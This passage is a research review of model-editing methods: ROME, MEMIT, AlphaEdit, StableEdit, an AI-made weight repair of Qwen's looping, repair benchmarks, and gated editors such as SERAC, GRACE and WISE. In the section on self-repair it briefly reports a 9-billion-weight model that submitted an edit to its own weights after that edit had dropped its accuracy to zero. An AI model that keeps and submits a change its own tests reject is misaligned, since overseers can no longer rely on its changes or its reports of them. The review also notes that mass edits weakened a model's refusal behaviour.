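Multi-hop questions, which combine an edited fact with another fact, are harder still. MQuAKE, a benchmark that Zhong and colleagues published in 2023, consists of such questions. An edit can make the model answer "Paris" without enabling it to get from that answer to the mayor of Paris.

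This weakness persists in newer methods. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested their editor StableEdit on Mistral-7B with close to 20,000 facts from Wikidata-style updates. The edited model answered 78.9% of the direct questions correctly but only 37.2% of the multi-hop ones. With one component of the method removed, editing left the model almost unchanged, and it scored 39.1% on the direct questions and 29.9% on the multi-hop ones. The full method's edits added about 40 percentage points on the facts themselves and 7 on their consequences.

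### Negated and true-or-false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* that editing teaches a model to associate a name with a word, largely regardless of what the sentence means. They applied nine methods to two models, making 2,000 edits to each. One edit changed the model's answer for the actress Danielle Darrieux's native language from French to English. They also asked the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On the CounterFact dataset, a Llama-3 model edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 95.6% of the ordinary prompts and 73.1% of the negated ones.

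The derivation explains part of this. The edit acts at the last token of the name, which a left-to-right model processes before "is not". The edited layer therefore adds the same vector at the name in both cases, and only later layers can take the negation into account.

But the same is true of facts a model learned in training. A fair comparison would need to measure how often an unedited model completes "is not" with "French". The result also varies by dataset. With facts from Wiki-Counterfact, the same combination gave the new answer to 65.4% of ordinary prompts and only 4.2% of negated ones, which contradicts the paper's statement that every method collapsed on all four datasets.

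The paper also reverses the experiment by editing with "is not English" and testing with "is". The CounterFact model then produced the negated word in 83.0% of cases. This is less serious than it sounds, because the search for v* only raises the probability of "English" after the prompt, so the edit amounts to an instruction to produce that word. The result does confirm that these editors can't interpret a statement as a reader would.

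The true-or-false test, in which edited models judge whether a statement containing the new fact is true, is harder to dismiss. Qwen2.5-7B, edited with MEMIT, produced the new answer for 93.4% of the CounterFact prompts but accepted only 37.3% of the matching statements. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 86.0% and 31.2%. In most cases, the model completed a sentence with the new fact but rejected the completed sentence as false.

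### Letting the model write its own answer

Many early evaluations used teacher forcing, which supplies the correct beginning of an answer while testing the rest. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the test gives the model "Horacio" and checks whether it continues with "Coppola", even if the model would have started with another name. The test also stops where the answer should end, so it doesn't measure anything the model would have added.

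In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and edited each model's answers to questions it had got wrong. Each edit started from the original model, so damage could not accumulate across edits. In a realistic test on Llama-2-7b-chat, six methods averaged 38.5%, whereas older evaluations typically report about 96%.

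The average understates how well closed-form editing did because it includes GRACE, at 1.2%, and WISE, at 21.6%, which both store new facts in an added memory. The closed-form methods ROME and MEMIT reached 58.5% and 55.2%, slightly below a simple fine-tuning method at 61.1%.

To find the cause, Yang and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8B:

| How the test works | ROME | MEMIT |
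|---|---|---|
| Supplies the correct earlier tokens | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Model writes its own tokens, cut off at the right length | 96.7% | 92.9% |
| Same, but another model judges the whole answer | 95.4% | 88.6% |
| Same, but the edited model decides when to stop | 47.8% | 46.1% |
| Same, with task instructions before the question | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Without task instructions, nearly all of the drop comes from letting the model continue generating text. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, an edited model repeated Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name over and over. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, another gave the intended answer, "April 1st", then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". So the edit usually puts the right words at the start of the answer, but it often fails to produce an answer that someone talking to the model could use.

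An edit can also fail when a model reasons before answering, because the model has time to find old evidence that the edit left in place. *CRANE* (2026) describes an edit to a model that can read images. The edit was meant to make the model identify a picture of the central library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, as Brasenose College, Oxford. It appeared to work almost perfectly with teacher forcing. But when the model wrote freely, it recognized the library in its reasoning, explicitly rejected the edited fact and gave the original answer.

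### Damage from many successive edits

Edits that are harmless one by one can add up, as a simple estimate shows. With 3,584 neurons, two random keys typically overlap by about 1.7%. If C = I and each edit pushes the output in a random direction, the pushes partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of the number of edits. The output for an unrelated key would then change by about half as much as one full edit after 1,000 edits, and by 1.7 times as much after 10,000. If the keys share a common component and the pushes do too, the total can instead grow in proportion to the number of edits.

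*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes two stages of damage, gradual forgetting and then catastrophic forgetting. Yang and colleagues found catastrophic forgetting within 1,000 edits. When the edits were made one at a time, three models answered about 0.1% of the edited questions correctly in the realistic test after editing with ROME, and at most 0.2% with MEMIT. The models also got almost all unrelated questions wrong, so the damage was general. MEMIT worked best when it wrote all 1,000 facts in a single batch, but accuracy was still below 30%.

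The study did not include AlphaEdit, which was a response to this problem. Fang and colleagues, who developed it, made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. The new answer became more probable than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. General language abilities stayed at their original level through 3,000 edits. But the score on similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, so the edits still spilled over considerably onto the most closely related facts, even though AlphaEdit projected them away from 100,000 sampled facts.

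Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", confirmed these scores and then continued to 10,000 edits. The table gives the share of edits for which the new answer was more probable than the old one:

| Edits | GPT-J | GPT2-XL | Llama3-8B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| 10,000 | 97.8% | 48.5% | 69.4% | 47.5% |

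The test compares only two answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. At 5,000 edits, all four models had effectively lost the new facts. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J's score had recovered and Llama3-8B's had partly recovered. This is still unexplained, and the study leaves open whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation.

Other abilities declined too. Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The model also became worse at telling requests it should refuse from harmless ones that sound dangerous, so an editor who only wanted to update facts would also have weakened a safety behaviour.

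The reproduction also found that, at 2,000 edits, text from the edited models was often incoherent even though the probability scores matched the original paper's. Suresh and Hariharan traced part of this to a fault in the code that generates text, but replacing that code did not fully fix the output of edited models. They could not determine whether the remaining incoherence came from the software or from the edits.

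How well the method works also depends on the model's architecture. On Qwen2.5-3B, 99.8% of edits succeeded and the score on similar subjects fell by only four points, but on Gemma2-2B the success rate was 45.3%. A likely reason is that Gemma 2 rescales the MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the vector added is not the one the formula calculated. A binary patch for one processor won't run on another either, but it fails immediately and obviously.

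### Claims of thousands or millions of safe edits

Published figures for AlphaEdit at large scale contradict each other. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports that AlphaEdit retained 2% of 7,000 edits on a Llama-3 model, while the competing method it introduces retained 92%. Ma and colleagues report that AlphaEdit retained 86.1% of 20,000 edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both tests used facts from the zsRE dataset. Ma and colleagues also found that AlphaEdit retained none on Mistral-7B, and 6.4% on Llama when the facts came from another dataset. Because the results vary this much, the test needs to be repeated on the model being edited before any of these figures can be relied on.

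A newer group of methods does much better. Gu (2025), in *UltraEdit*, claims high accuracy after as many as two million edits, and StableEdit builds on the same idea. For each new fact, StableEdit takes the key and the gradient at the layer's output, which gives the direction in which that output should move. It subtracts the running average of all gradients so far and rescales what is left, so that no direction dominates. It then calculates the weight change with a formula of the same form as MEMIT's:

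`Δ = VHᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹`

H contains the new keys and V the rescaled changes. This formula has only a constant matrix, λI, where MEMIT has the covariance of the old keys, so it protects no stored fact in particular. Its stability comes mainly from the subtraction, which removes the component that all the edits share. Successive weight changes are then nearly perpendicular and interfere less. Ma and colleagues prove this under assumptions about how slowly the gradients drift, and their measurements agree. They also found that starting halfway through a sequence of edits gave worse results than running all of it, because the early edits provide a better estimate of the average.

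After 500,000 edits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 72.4% of the edited questions correctly, up from 24.9% before editing. It answered 66.9% of the reworded questions correctly. In a separate run of 30,000 edits, its scores on five standard language tasks stayed close to the original model's. Large numbers of edits destroyed models when made with ROME and MEMIT, and these results are strong evidence that this can be avoided. The evidence that any given edit will work is much weaker, since about 138,000 of the 500,000 edits failed even on the direct question.

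The model's answers to unrelated questions changed too, and its accuracy on them rose from 38.9% to 53.8%, probably because it learned from half a million short answers what kind of answer the test requires. The improvement is welcome in an update, but it resembles further training more than a patch, which should leave unrelated answers unchanged, even the wrong ones.

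## Repairing a fault by editing a few columns

ROME and its successors write new facts into a model, but a weight edit from November 2026 is closer to most binary patches, which fix a fault. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed about 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

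Takehi and colleagues at MIT call the method weight-space programming. A language model inspects another network and computes new values for its weights, without gradient descent. Astra created the handwritten Breakout network from scratch in the same project, but in the Qwen experiment it had to repair trained weights.

### How Astra found the loop direction

In thinking mode, Qwen3.5-0.8B writes out its reasoning before it answers. It often gets stuck repeating the same few lines until it runs out of tokens, and Qwen warns about this in the model card. In the MIT test, 93% of the MATH-500 answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

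Astra worked in a Python session with the weights loaded and was allowed 50 forward passes, each on a batch of practice problems or other texts. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026), a post by four researchers at UC San Diego, reports that Astra's instructions named looping as a possible problem but gave no remedy. So Astra confirmed a suspected fault but had to work out the repair itself.

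Takehi and colleagues released the complete logs. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, uses them to retrace the steps:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. One text in each pair reasoned productively, and the other was a looping version of the same reasoning.
2. It ran all eight texts through the model and recorded the residual stream at one layer for every token.
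3. It averaged the vectors from the looping texts, subtracted the average from the productive texts, and scaled the difference to length 1.

The result is a vector u, the direction in which the residual stream shifts when the model loops. Because both texts in a pair have the same subject, the subject largely cancels out in the subtraction.

### Subtracting the direction from 64 columns

Astra then edited the down-projections of layers 15 and 19. If d_i is the column of neuron i, the dot product uᵀd_i measures how far that column points along u, and therefore how strongly the neuron pushes the model towards looping when it is active. The edit subtracts a multiple α of this component:

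`d_i′ = d_i − α(uᵀd_i)u`

Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, write the same operation for a whole matrix:

`W′ = W − α u uᵀ W M`

M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each column to edit and a 0 for every other column. Researchers call this operation a projection edit. It removes the component along u at α = 1 and reverses it at larger values. For example, if u = (1, 0), the column (4, 2) becomes (0, 2) at α = 1 and (−20, 2) at α = 6.

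Astra tried several versions on fresh batches of practice problems:

| Columns edited in each layer | α | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | about 9% |
| All 3,584 | 1 | 33% |
| All 3,584 | 2 | 43% |
| All 3,584 | 3 | 48% |
| 64 | 6 | 55% |

The final edit changes only the 64 columns in each layer that wrote the most along u when the model was looping. That makes

`2 layers × 64 columns × 1,024 numbers = 131,072 weights`

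Rounding to bf16 left 884 of these unchanged. Finding u took about 15 minutes, and choosing the columns and α took about eight hours.

Accuracy kept rising beyond α = 1, although removing these two layers' contribution should have worked best if they were the only cause of the loops. This suggests that other layers also push towards looping and that the edit works partly by counteracting them. A measurement in *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) is consistent with this. On looping text, the cosine between the residual stream and u (1 if they point the same way) was above 0.2 at both layers, and Astra's edit lowered it to 0.065 and 0.099.

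Like ROME's edits, the change to each matrix has rank one and acts on every token. It adds a multiple of u that depends on how active the 64 neurons are, even when the model is reasoning well. Syed found that these neurons write only 40–56% more along u in looping text than in reasoning that finishes normally, so the multiple added during normal reasoning is about two thirds the size of the one added during a loop.

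### Recovering the behaviour without the original weights

A projection edit can repair a model's behaviour without restoring its original weights. Bolla and colleagues illustrate this with a column (1, 2) that damage changes to (4, 2) by adding (3, 0). Subtracting the damage would restore (1, 2), but the editor can't separate the damage from the original because the file contains only their sum. Projection instead removes the entire horizontal component, leaving (0, 2). This eliminates the harmful 3, but also the original 1 and anything the model used it for.

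Training itself produced the loops in Qwen3.5-0.8B, so there is no intact copy to compare with the repaired model, as there can be with a corrupted executable. The repair can only be judged by how the model behaves.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) damaged a model deliberately, so there was an original to compare with the repair. They overwrote eight rows of a down-projection in a 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model with noise 200 times as large as the matrix's normal values. The damaged copy solved almost nothing. They then gave it to the undamaged model to repair, saying only that some values were corrupted. The undamaged model could run the copy and read its weights, but had no access to the original values. It found the matrix and wrote new values into the damaged rows, which raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 0% to 33%. On six image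 tests that it had not used during the repair, accuracy returned to 83% of the original level.

Smaller models were much worse editors. When the 9-billion-weight version tried to improve its own healthy weights, its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero, and it submitted the edit anyway. The 27-billion-weight model often withdrew edits that tests did not support, including in five of eight sessions that had a final check on reserved problems. The best edit from those sessions gained 6.6 percentage points.

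### What the Qwen repair gained

The edit helped on tests that Astra had not practised on as well as on mathematics. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93% | 33% |

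Barry and Syed both reproduced the gain. In Barry's run, the released edit raised the MATH-500 score from 7.0% to 50.9%. But the gain came from removing an obstacle. Takehi and colleagues write that the edit "lets the model finish answers it could already work out". When they repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, its score went from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

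Syed's results support this interpretation. With thinking mode off, the unedited Qwen model scored 41.0% on MATH-500 and 55.5% on GSM8K. Turning off that one option gave about four fifths of the gain from the edit, though the comparison is rough because the sampling settings differed from MIT's. With thinking off, Astra's edit did not help on MATH-500. The edited model scored 37.2%, and the difference from the unedited model's score could be due to chance.

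The edit also didn't make the model concise. In Syed's reproduction, the median answer took 23,000 tokens. The edited model would have scored only 6.7% with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 27.5% with a limit of 16,000, so users who can't allow very long answers would hardly benefit.

Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra's results did not improve steadily with more forward passes. Its edit brought IFEval to 49.0% with ten passes, but with 25, IFEval reached only 39.9% and MATH-500 only 14.1%. Takehi and colleagues ran Astra once at each budget, so its success with 50 passes may have been partly luck.

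### Other ways to stop the loops

Maier also objects that Takehi and colleagues did not compare the edit with simpler remedies, such as different sampling settings, which control how the model picks each token. The most obvious setting is a presence penalty, which lowers the score of every token that the model has already used. According to *Keel* (2026), Qwen's model card recommends a penalty of 1.5 against endless repetition. The MIT evaluation applied this penalty, and 93% of the answers still hit the limit.

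Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, reduces the loops. The original plan for *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Claude as the editor, was to use a temperature of 1.0, as the model card suggests for general text. The unedited model looped less at that setting, which left less for an edit to fix, so the replication went back to MIT's value of 0.6. With thinking off, none of 256 answers to a few easy prompts hit the limit. How much the repair helps therefore depends heavily on the settings used to measure it. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) calls the MIT experiment's starting point a pathological baseline.

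Another remedy, budget forcing, ends the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and makes the model answer. *Temporal Weight Surgery* (2026) compares it with an Astra edit of the same Qwen model on questions about videos. The edit scored 4.55 points higher than switching thinking off, but 1.35 points lower than budget forcing, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A mild repetition penalty let about as many answers finish as the edit did. Those answers scored slightly lower than the ones finished in ordinary thinking mode (27.4 against 29.5), though thinking mode may have finished mainly the easier questions.

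These remedies don't change the weights, but they work only if whoever runs the model applies them. An edited checkpoint already includes the repair, which is a practical reason to patch the file even when a setting would work equally well. Programmers patch executables for the same reason when they can't rely on every user to change an option.

### How much of the repair depended on Astra

The MIT post opens with experiments in which Astra recognises a network's purpose just by reading its raw weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the Qwen repair used a completely different technique. The networks that Astra read as numbers had between 17,000 and 172,000 weights. To repair Qwen, it wrote Python programs and ran the model on practice problems, as a human engineer would. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret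 model weights, too*, reports that the engineer Sean Goedecke made a similar criticism.

The objection is correct about what the experiment demonstrates, but it doesn't make the repair any worse, since a patch works or fails regardless of how its author found it. Honnibal also grants that models from a year or two earlier would have failed at the task.

The repair may not have needed a language model, because Astra was applying a known method. The UC San Diego researchers show that the repair is a special case of activation steering, in which the edited columns supply the vector and the neurons' activations set its strength. Steering researchers had already found directions by subtracting averages. Astra's best decision may have been to write the example texts itself, since the UC San Diego researchers found that such texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real answers did.

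Barry replaced Astra's eight-hour search for columns and strengths with a standard optimisation problem. Any edit of this kind has the form Δ = u vᵀ, where v has one number for each neuron, and it adds v·a(x) times u to a token with activations a(x). The aim is to push hard on looping tokens and hardly at all on productive ones:

`minimise |v_1| + |v_2| + … + |v_n|`

`v·a(x) ≤ −δ on looping tokens`

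`|v·a(x)| ≤ ε on productive tokens`

This is a linear program, which efficient algorithms can solve. In practice no v meets every condition, so Barry's version adds a penalty for each violation. Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to make most entries exactly zero, and Barry then kept only eight columns per layer. Each solve took about a minute.

| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
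|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, automatic direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

For the last row, a simple repetition detector labelled the model's own answers, so no language model helped find the direction. The result was only slightly worse. However, Barry used the two layers that Astra had chosen and already knew that this kind of edit would work. The linear program replaces the slowest part of the search, but not the decision to look for a loop direction.

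Bolla and colleagues compared a language model with fixed rules more directly. They planted faults in five small language models by pushing 64 columns in each of two layers along one direction. The small models had to complete a sentence with the right adjective, such as "hot" or "cold". To repair the faults, a language model could choose the layers, columns, strength and method for estimating the direction, test a few candidates, and pick one. The alternatives were a fixed rule, a scripted selection and an automatic search.

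The language model rarely outperformed all the other methods. On Pythia, its edits reached 65.62% accuracy, compared with 66.15% for the fixed rule and 0% for the automatic search. On two other models, it matched the automatic search. After a more complicated fault that also affected the attention layers, the language model and the script both raised average accuracy from 24.89% to 71.25%.

This is partly because the planted faults lay along one direction and the available tool removes exactly that kind of fault, so little was left to decide. On models without a planted fault, scripted projection produced only small gains or losses.

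A fixed recipe can also fail to find an acceptable edit. *Keel* includes an automatic method that removes a direction and keeps the edit only if it passes a test on new questions. The method found an acceptable edit for Qwen3.5-0.8B. On the 2-billion-weight version, the edit lowered accuracy at full strength in every layer the method tried, and it returned the original weights.

### Training a few weights instead

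Syed trained only a small number of Qwen's weights, using gradients to choose which ones. The training examples were the model's own correct answers to other mathematics problems. Training 1,398 weights took about seven minutes on one GPU.

Under MIT's settings, with unfinished answers counted as wrong, this trained edit scored 45.7% and Astra's edit scored 52.1%. Astra's model finished fewer of its answers (67.8%, compared with 87.6%) but got a larger share of the finished ones right (76.8%, compared with 52.2%). The trained edit used an average of 6,861 tokens per answer, compared with 21,966 for Astra's, and was more accurate at every token limit up to 16,000.

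Most of the trained weights were in four columns of the attention layers in the first three blocks. The inputs to these columns hardly vary. If a column's input is always close to 2, adding Δ to the column adds about 2Δ to the residual stream at every token. Many networks add such a constant with separate weights called biases, but this model's linear layers have none. Training had in effect turned ordinary columns into biases. Syed checked this by adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model, and the result was as accurate as an edit confined to the four columns.

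An edit like this changes only a small part of the file but has the same effect on every token, so the number of changed weights is a poor measure of how selective a patch is.

Syed then combined Astra's edit with a larger trained edit of 139,750 weights. The two edits share only 58 positions. At full strength, the combination scored 49.7%, slightly below Astra's edit alone, because the model stopped thinking too soon. With the trained edit at half strength, the score rose to 62.2%, using about half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. Two binary patches at separate addresses can also interfere if one uses what the other computes, but a programmer can trace that connection. Edits to weights always combine in the residual stream, and Syed could find a good balance only by testing.

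### Sixteen searches on two Qwen models

*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* gives a better idea of how reliably Astra finds a useful edit. It reports 16 searches on Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B, covering seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine, general knowledge, coding and instruction following. Each search allowed up to 50 runs of the model. Astra chose its final edit using development questions, and the result was then tested on held-out questions. In six searches, Astra found no edit it could rely on and kept the original weights.

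Three of the searches had the same target, mathematics on the smaller model. All three ended with an edit to the down-projection of layer 23, but the edits had little else in common:

| Search | Values changed | Share of the matrix | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,023 | 0.03% | 29.45 points |
| Second | 1,037,572 | 28% | 5.00 points |
| Third | 1,981,083 | 54% | 27.30 points |

The first edit changed all but one of the numbers in a single neuron's column. It produced almost six times the gain of the second edit, which changed about a thousand times as many values. Someone who ran the search only once could have found either edit, which supports Maier's concern about single runs.

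These edits also weaken the idea that the loops have one location in the network. Astra's original repair was in layers 15 and 19, Syed's training worked mainly through layers 0 to 2, and these searches used layer 23. As Hase and colleagues found for facts, a successful edit to a layer does not show that the fault was in that layer.

Large gains on the development questions often disappeared in the held-out test. On a medical benchmark, the best edit to the smaller model gained 17.19 points on the development questions but only 0.24 on the held-out questions. One reason is that if Astra tries many edits on small samples and selects the one with the highest score, part of that score will usually be due to luck.

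A held-out test can also be too easy to show a gain. A mathematics edit to the 9B model raised its score in development by 29.69 points, from 54.69% to 84.38%, but lowered its MATH-500 score by 0.35 points. The unedited model already scored 97.70% on MATH-500, which left almost no room for improvement. Still, the edit brought no benefit on these questions, and Astra was right to discard it.

The 9B model gained little on any held-out test. The edits that Astra kept added 1.85 points in instruction following, 3.03 in science problems and 1.54 in scientific coding. The smaller model gained 36.72 points in instruction following and 17.11 in science problems, but did not improve in scientific coding.

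The smaller model probably improved across so many subjects because the edits relieved the same underlying fault. Its mathematics edit alone raised the science score by 20.10 points, more than the 17.11 points from the edit made for science. That edit also added 12.18 points in instruction following. This looks like the kind of spillover a repair should have, just as fixing a bug in a shared function should restore every program feature the bug broke.

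### Finding planted faults

With a natural fault like Qwen's loops, nobody knows what the correct weights would be. *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses planted faults, whose exact repair is known. Its benchmark contains 42 public networks with about 1 million to 230 million weights, including language models, image classifiers and speech models. A coding agent inserted two or three bugs into each, changing at most 3% of the weights.

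The bugs rearrange what a network has learned without deleting any of it. In a toy example, the first layer of a digit classifier has 16 units that respond to pen strokes. One bug mirrors six of these units, so they respond to strokes flipped left to right. The other makes the second layer read the outputs of those six units in the wrong order. Every problem had to pass three checks: the changed weights had to look normal, shortcuts such as deleting or retraining the damaged part had to recover less than half of the lost performance, and a known repair had to recover nearly all of it.

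An agent then had 25 minutes of working time and 50 forward passes to repair the network, without gradients. Nobody told it that the weights had been altered. It knew only the network's current score and the original score, which the instructions attributed to another network of the same design. Faro and colleagues measured the share of lost performance that it won back on hidden test data:

`recovery = (repaired − modified) / (original − modified)`

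For example, if the bugs lower a classifier's accuracy from 71% to 12% and the repair raises it to 49%, the recovery is (49 − 12) / (71 − 12), or 63% of the lost accuracy. A problem counts as solved when recovery is at least 75%.

| Agent | Average recovery | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 49% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 33% | 21% |
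| Gemini 4 Neon | 28% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16% | 5% |

These are six of the 19 models tested. GPT-6 Astra, which made the Qwen repair, solved 29% of the problems in September's version, and its November successor solved 73%. No model released before September solved more than one of the 42 problems. The ranking differs from the one for executables, where Claude Opus 5.5 made nearly all of the requested edits. The executable tasks specified the change and included tests of a small program, while these networks came with no indication of what was wrong.

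Most agents located the bugs but usually failed afterwards, by undoing a correct edit because the score had not improved. The bugs in each network mask one another, and fixing just one recovers less than 20% of the loss. In the digit classifier, restoring the order of the six outputs helps little while the units themselves are still mirrored. In the strongest runs, agents kept such edits and compared the network's internal activity on the same inputs before and after each change.

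On nine of the problems, Gemini 4 Neon's average recovery rose from 25% to 83% when it had two hours instead of 25 minutes. Eleven of the 42 problems were not solved by any model at the standard limit.

Like Bolla and colleagues, Faro and colleagues do not require a repair to restore the original values. If two neurons swap places and the next layer's weights are reordered to match, the network computes the same function with different weights. A repair that produced this network would fail a byte-by-byte comparison with the original file but pass a test on hidden data. However, a repair can also pass that test and still give wrong outputs on inputs the data do not include.

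## Edits that act only on chosen inputs

A trampoline can begin with a check, so that the new code acts only when a condition holds. The closest equivalent in a network is a gated edit, which has a detector and a correction. The detector compares the current activation vector with a stored vector called the key, and the layer adds the correction to its output only if the two vectors are similar enough. ROME's edits and the repair of Qwen's loops have no such condition.

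### A detector with a threshold of 0.9

Suppose an editor wants a model to place the Space Needle in Paris. The editor runs the question through the model, saves the vector at one layer, and scales it to length 1 to get the key k. For every later input, the detector scales the new vector x to length 1 as well and takes the dot product of the two:

`output = MLP(x) + c, if k·x > 0.9`

`output = MLP(x), otherwise`

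The vector c is the correction that leads to "Paris". Here is how the gated edit compares with a rank-one edit that has the same key and no covariance term:

| Input | Score k·x | Gated edit | Rank-one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original question | 1.00 | full correction | 100% |
| A question about another tower | 0.60 | none | 60% |
| A paraphrase of the original | 0.85 | none | 85% |

The gate stops the edit from spilling over onto the other tower, but it also misses the paraphrase, which scores 0.85. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 would catch the paraphrase, but if "Who designed the Space Needle?" scores 0.87, the model may then answer "Paris" to that question too. No threshold accepts 0.85 while rejecting 0.87, so moving the threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. Reducing both requires vectors that separate the two questions better. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model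 Editing* (2024) describes a small network trained to place paraphrases closer to the edit than irrelevant prompts.

### SERAC: a separate model for edited questions

In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) introduce SERAC, a system that checks whether an edit applies before a question reaches the original model. SERAC stores each edit as text, such as the question "Who is the UK PM?" with the answer "Boris Johnson". A small network called the scope classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit applies to a new question. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second small model receives the question and that edit, and writes the answer. Otherwise the original model answers, with its weights unchanged. This is more like intercepting a library call with `LD_PRELOAD` than like a trampoline, and it works even without access to the weights.

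With ten edits to a question-answering model, SERAC correctly answered 98.6% of the questions the edits should affect and changed 0.9% of the other answers. A harder test added questions whose answers follow from an edit, such as where Boris Johnson is prime minister, and unrelated questions that resemble an edit. On this test, SERAC correctly answered 91.3% of the affected questions and changed 2.8% of the other answers, while the next best method correctly answered 51.5% of the affected questions.

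Most of the remaining errors came from the classifier. It recognised 98.5% of the easy questions that an edit covered, but only 85.5% of the hard ones. In a fact-checking task, it rejected 70.6% of the claims that resembled an edit but were not covered by it. SERAC also needs a large set of example edits to train the classifier, and its small second model lacks the knowledge of the model it replaces.

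### GRACE: a codebook of corrections

GRACE (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, *Aging with GRACE*, 2022) moves the gate inside the model. It attaches a codebook to one layer, and each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the activation saved when the model made a mistake. The value is a vector, found by gradient descent, that makes the later layers produce the right answer. If a new activation lies within the radius of its nearest key, the value replaces the layer's output at the last token of the prompt.

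When a new mistake falls near an existing key that has the same correct answer, GRACE widens that key's radius. If the answers differ, it adds a new key and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys. 1,000 edits to a small T5 model therefore needed only 137 keys. The model's score on the edited questions rose from 0.31 to 0.96, while its score on its original test fell from 0.72 to 0.69. Fine-tuning on the same mistakes gave scores of 0.82 on the edited questions and 0.56 on the original test. With the codebook, the model took about 1.32 times as long to answer.

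Removing an edit is as simple as restoring a program's old bytes. *TANSAR* (2026) notes that deleting a codebook entry restores the unedited layer for that key. But GRACE doesn't update the consequences of a fact. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of an edit that changes the latest pandemic in the US from swine flu to COVID but doesn't change the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic.

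GRACE's main weakness on larger models is that its edits often fail when a question is reworded. In tests by other researchers, a single edit to Llama-2-7B worked for only 36% of reworded questions, and after 1,000 edits the figure was 8%. Larger starting radii help with rewording but also take in more unrelated inputs. Edits can fail even on the original wording when the test scores text that the model writes itself. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, found that none of 147 GRACE edits to GPT-J worked, similar to the result of Yang and colleagues' realistic test.

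### WISE: an edited copy of one matrix

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, use the edit itself as the detector. WISE copies the down-projection W of one fairly late layer and trains the copy, W′, on the corrections. For each input, it measures how much the copy would change the layer's output:

`score(x) = ‖(W′ − W) a(x)‖`

WISE computes a score for each input. If the score exceeds the smallest score of any edited question, the layer uses the edited weights W′, and otherwise it uses the original weights W. An ungated edit makes many small changes to unrelated outputs, which WISE in effect sets to zero. During training, an extra loss term raises the score on edited questions and lowers it on unrelated text.

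After 1,000 edits, Llama-2-7B answered 77% of the edited questions and 72% of their rewordings correctly, and nearly all its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. Without the extra training term, it got 84% and 79% right but kept only 72% of its unrelated answers. The worked example shows the same tradeoff. The copy increased the number of weights by 0.64% and the running time by about 3%.

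Wang and colleagues also tested a version that spreads 3,000 edits over several copies and picks one for each question. It averaged 0.73 over the three measures, compared with 0.82 when the test supplied the correct copy, so choosing the wrong copy caused a large part of the remaining error.

### Later designs

Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, went back to GRACE's codebook but replaced its distance test with a threshold on the dot product of unit vectors, as in the worked example. They compared it with older methods by making 1,000 edits to Llama-3.1-8B:

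| Method | Edited questions | Reworded questions | Unrelated answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 99% | 5% | 100% |
| WISE | 62% | 59% | 99% |
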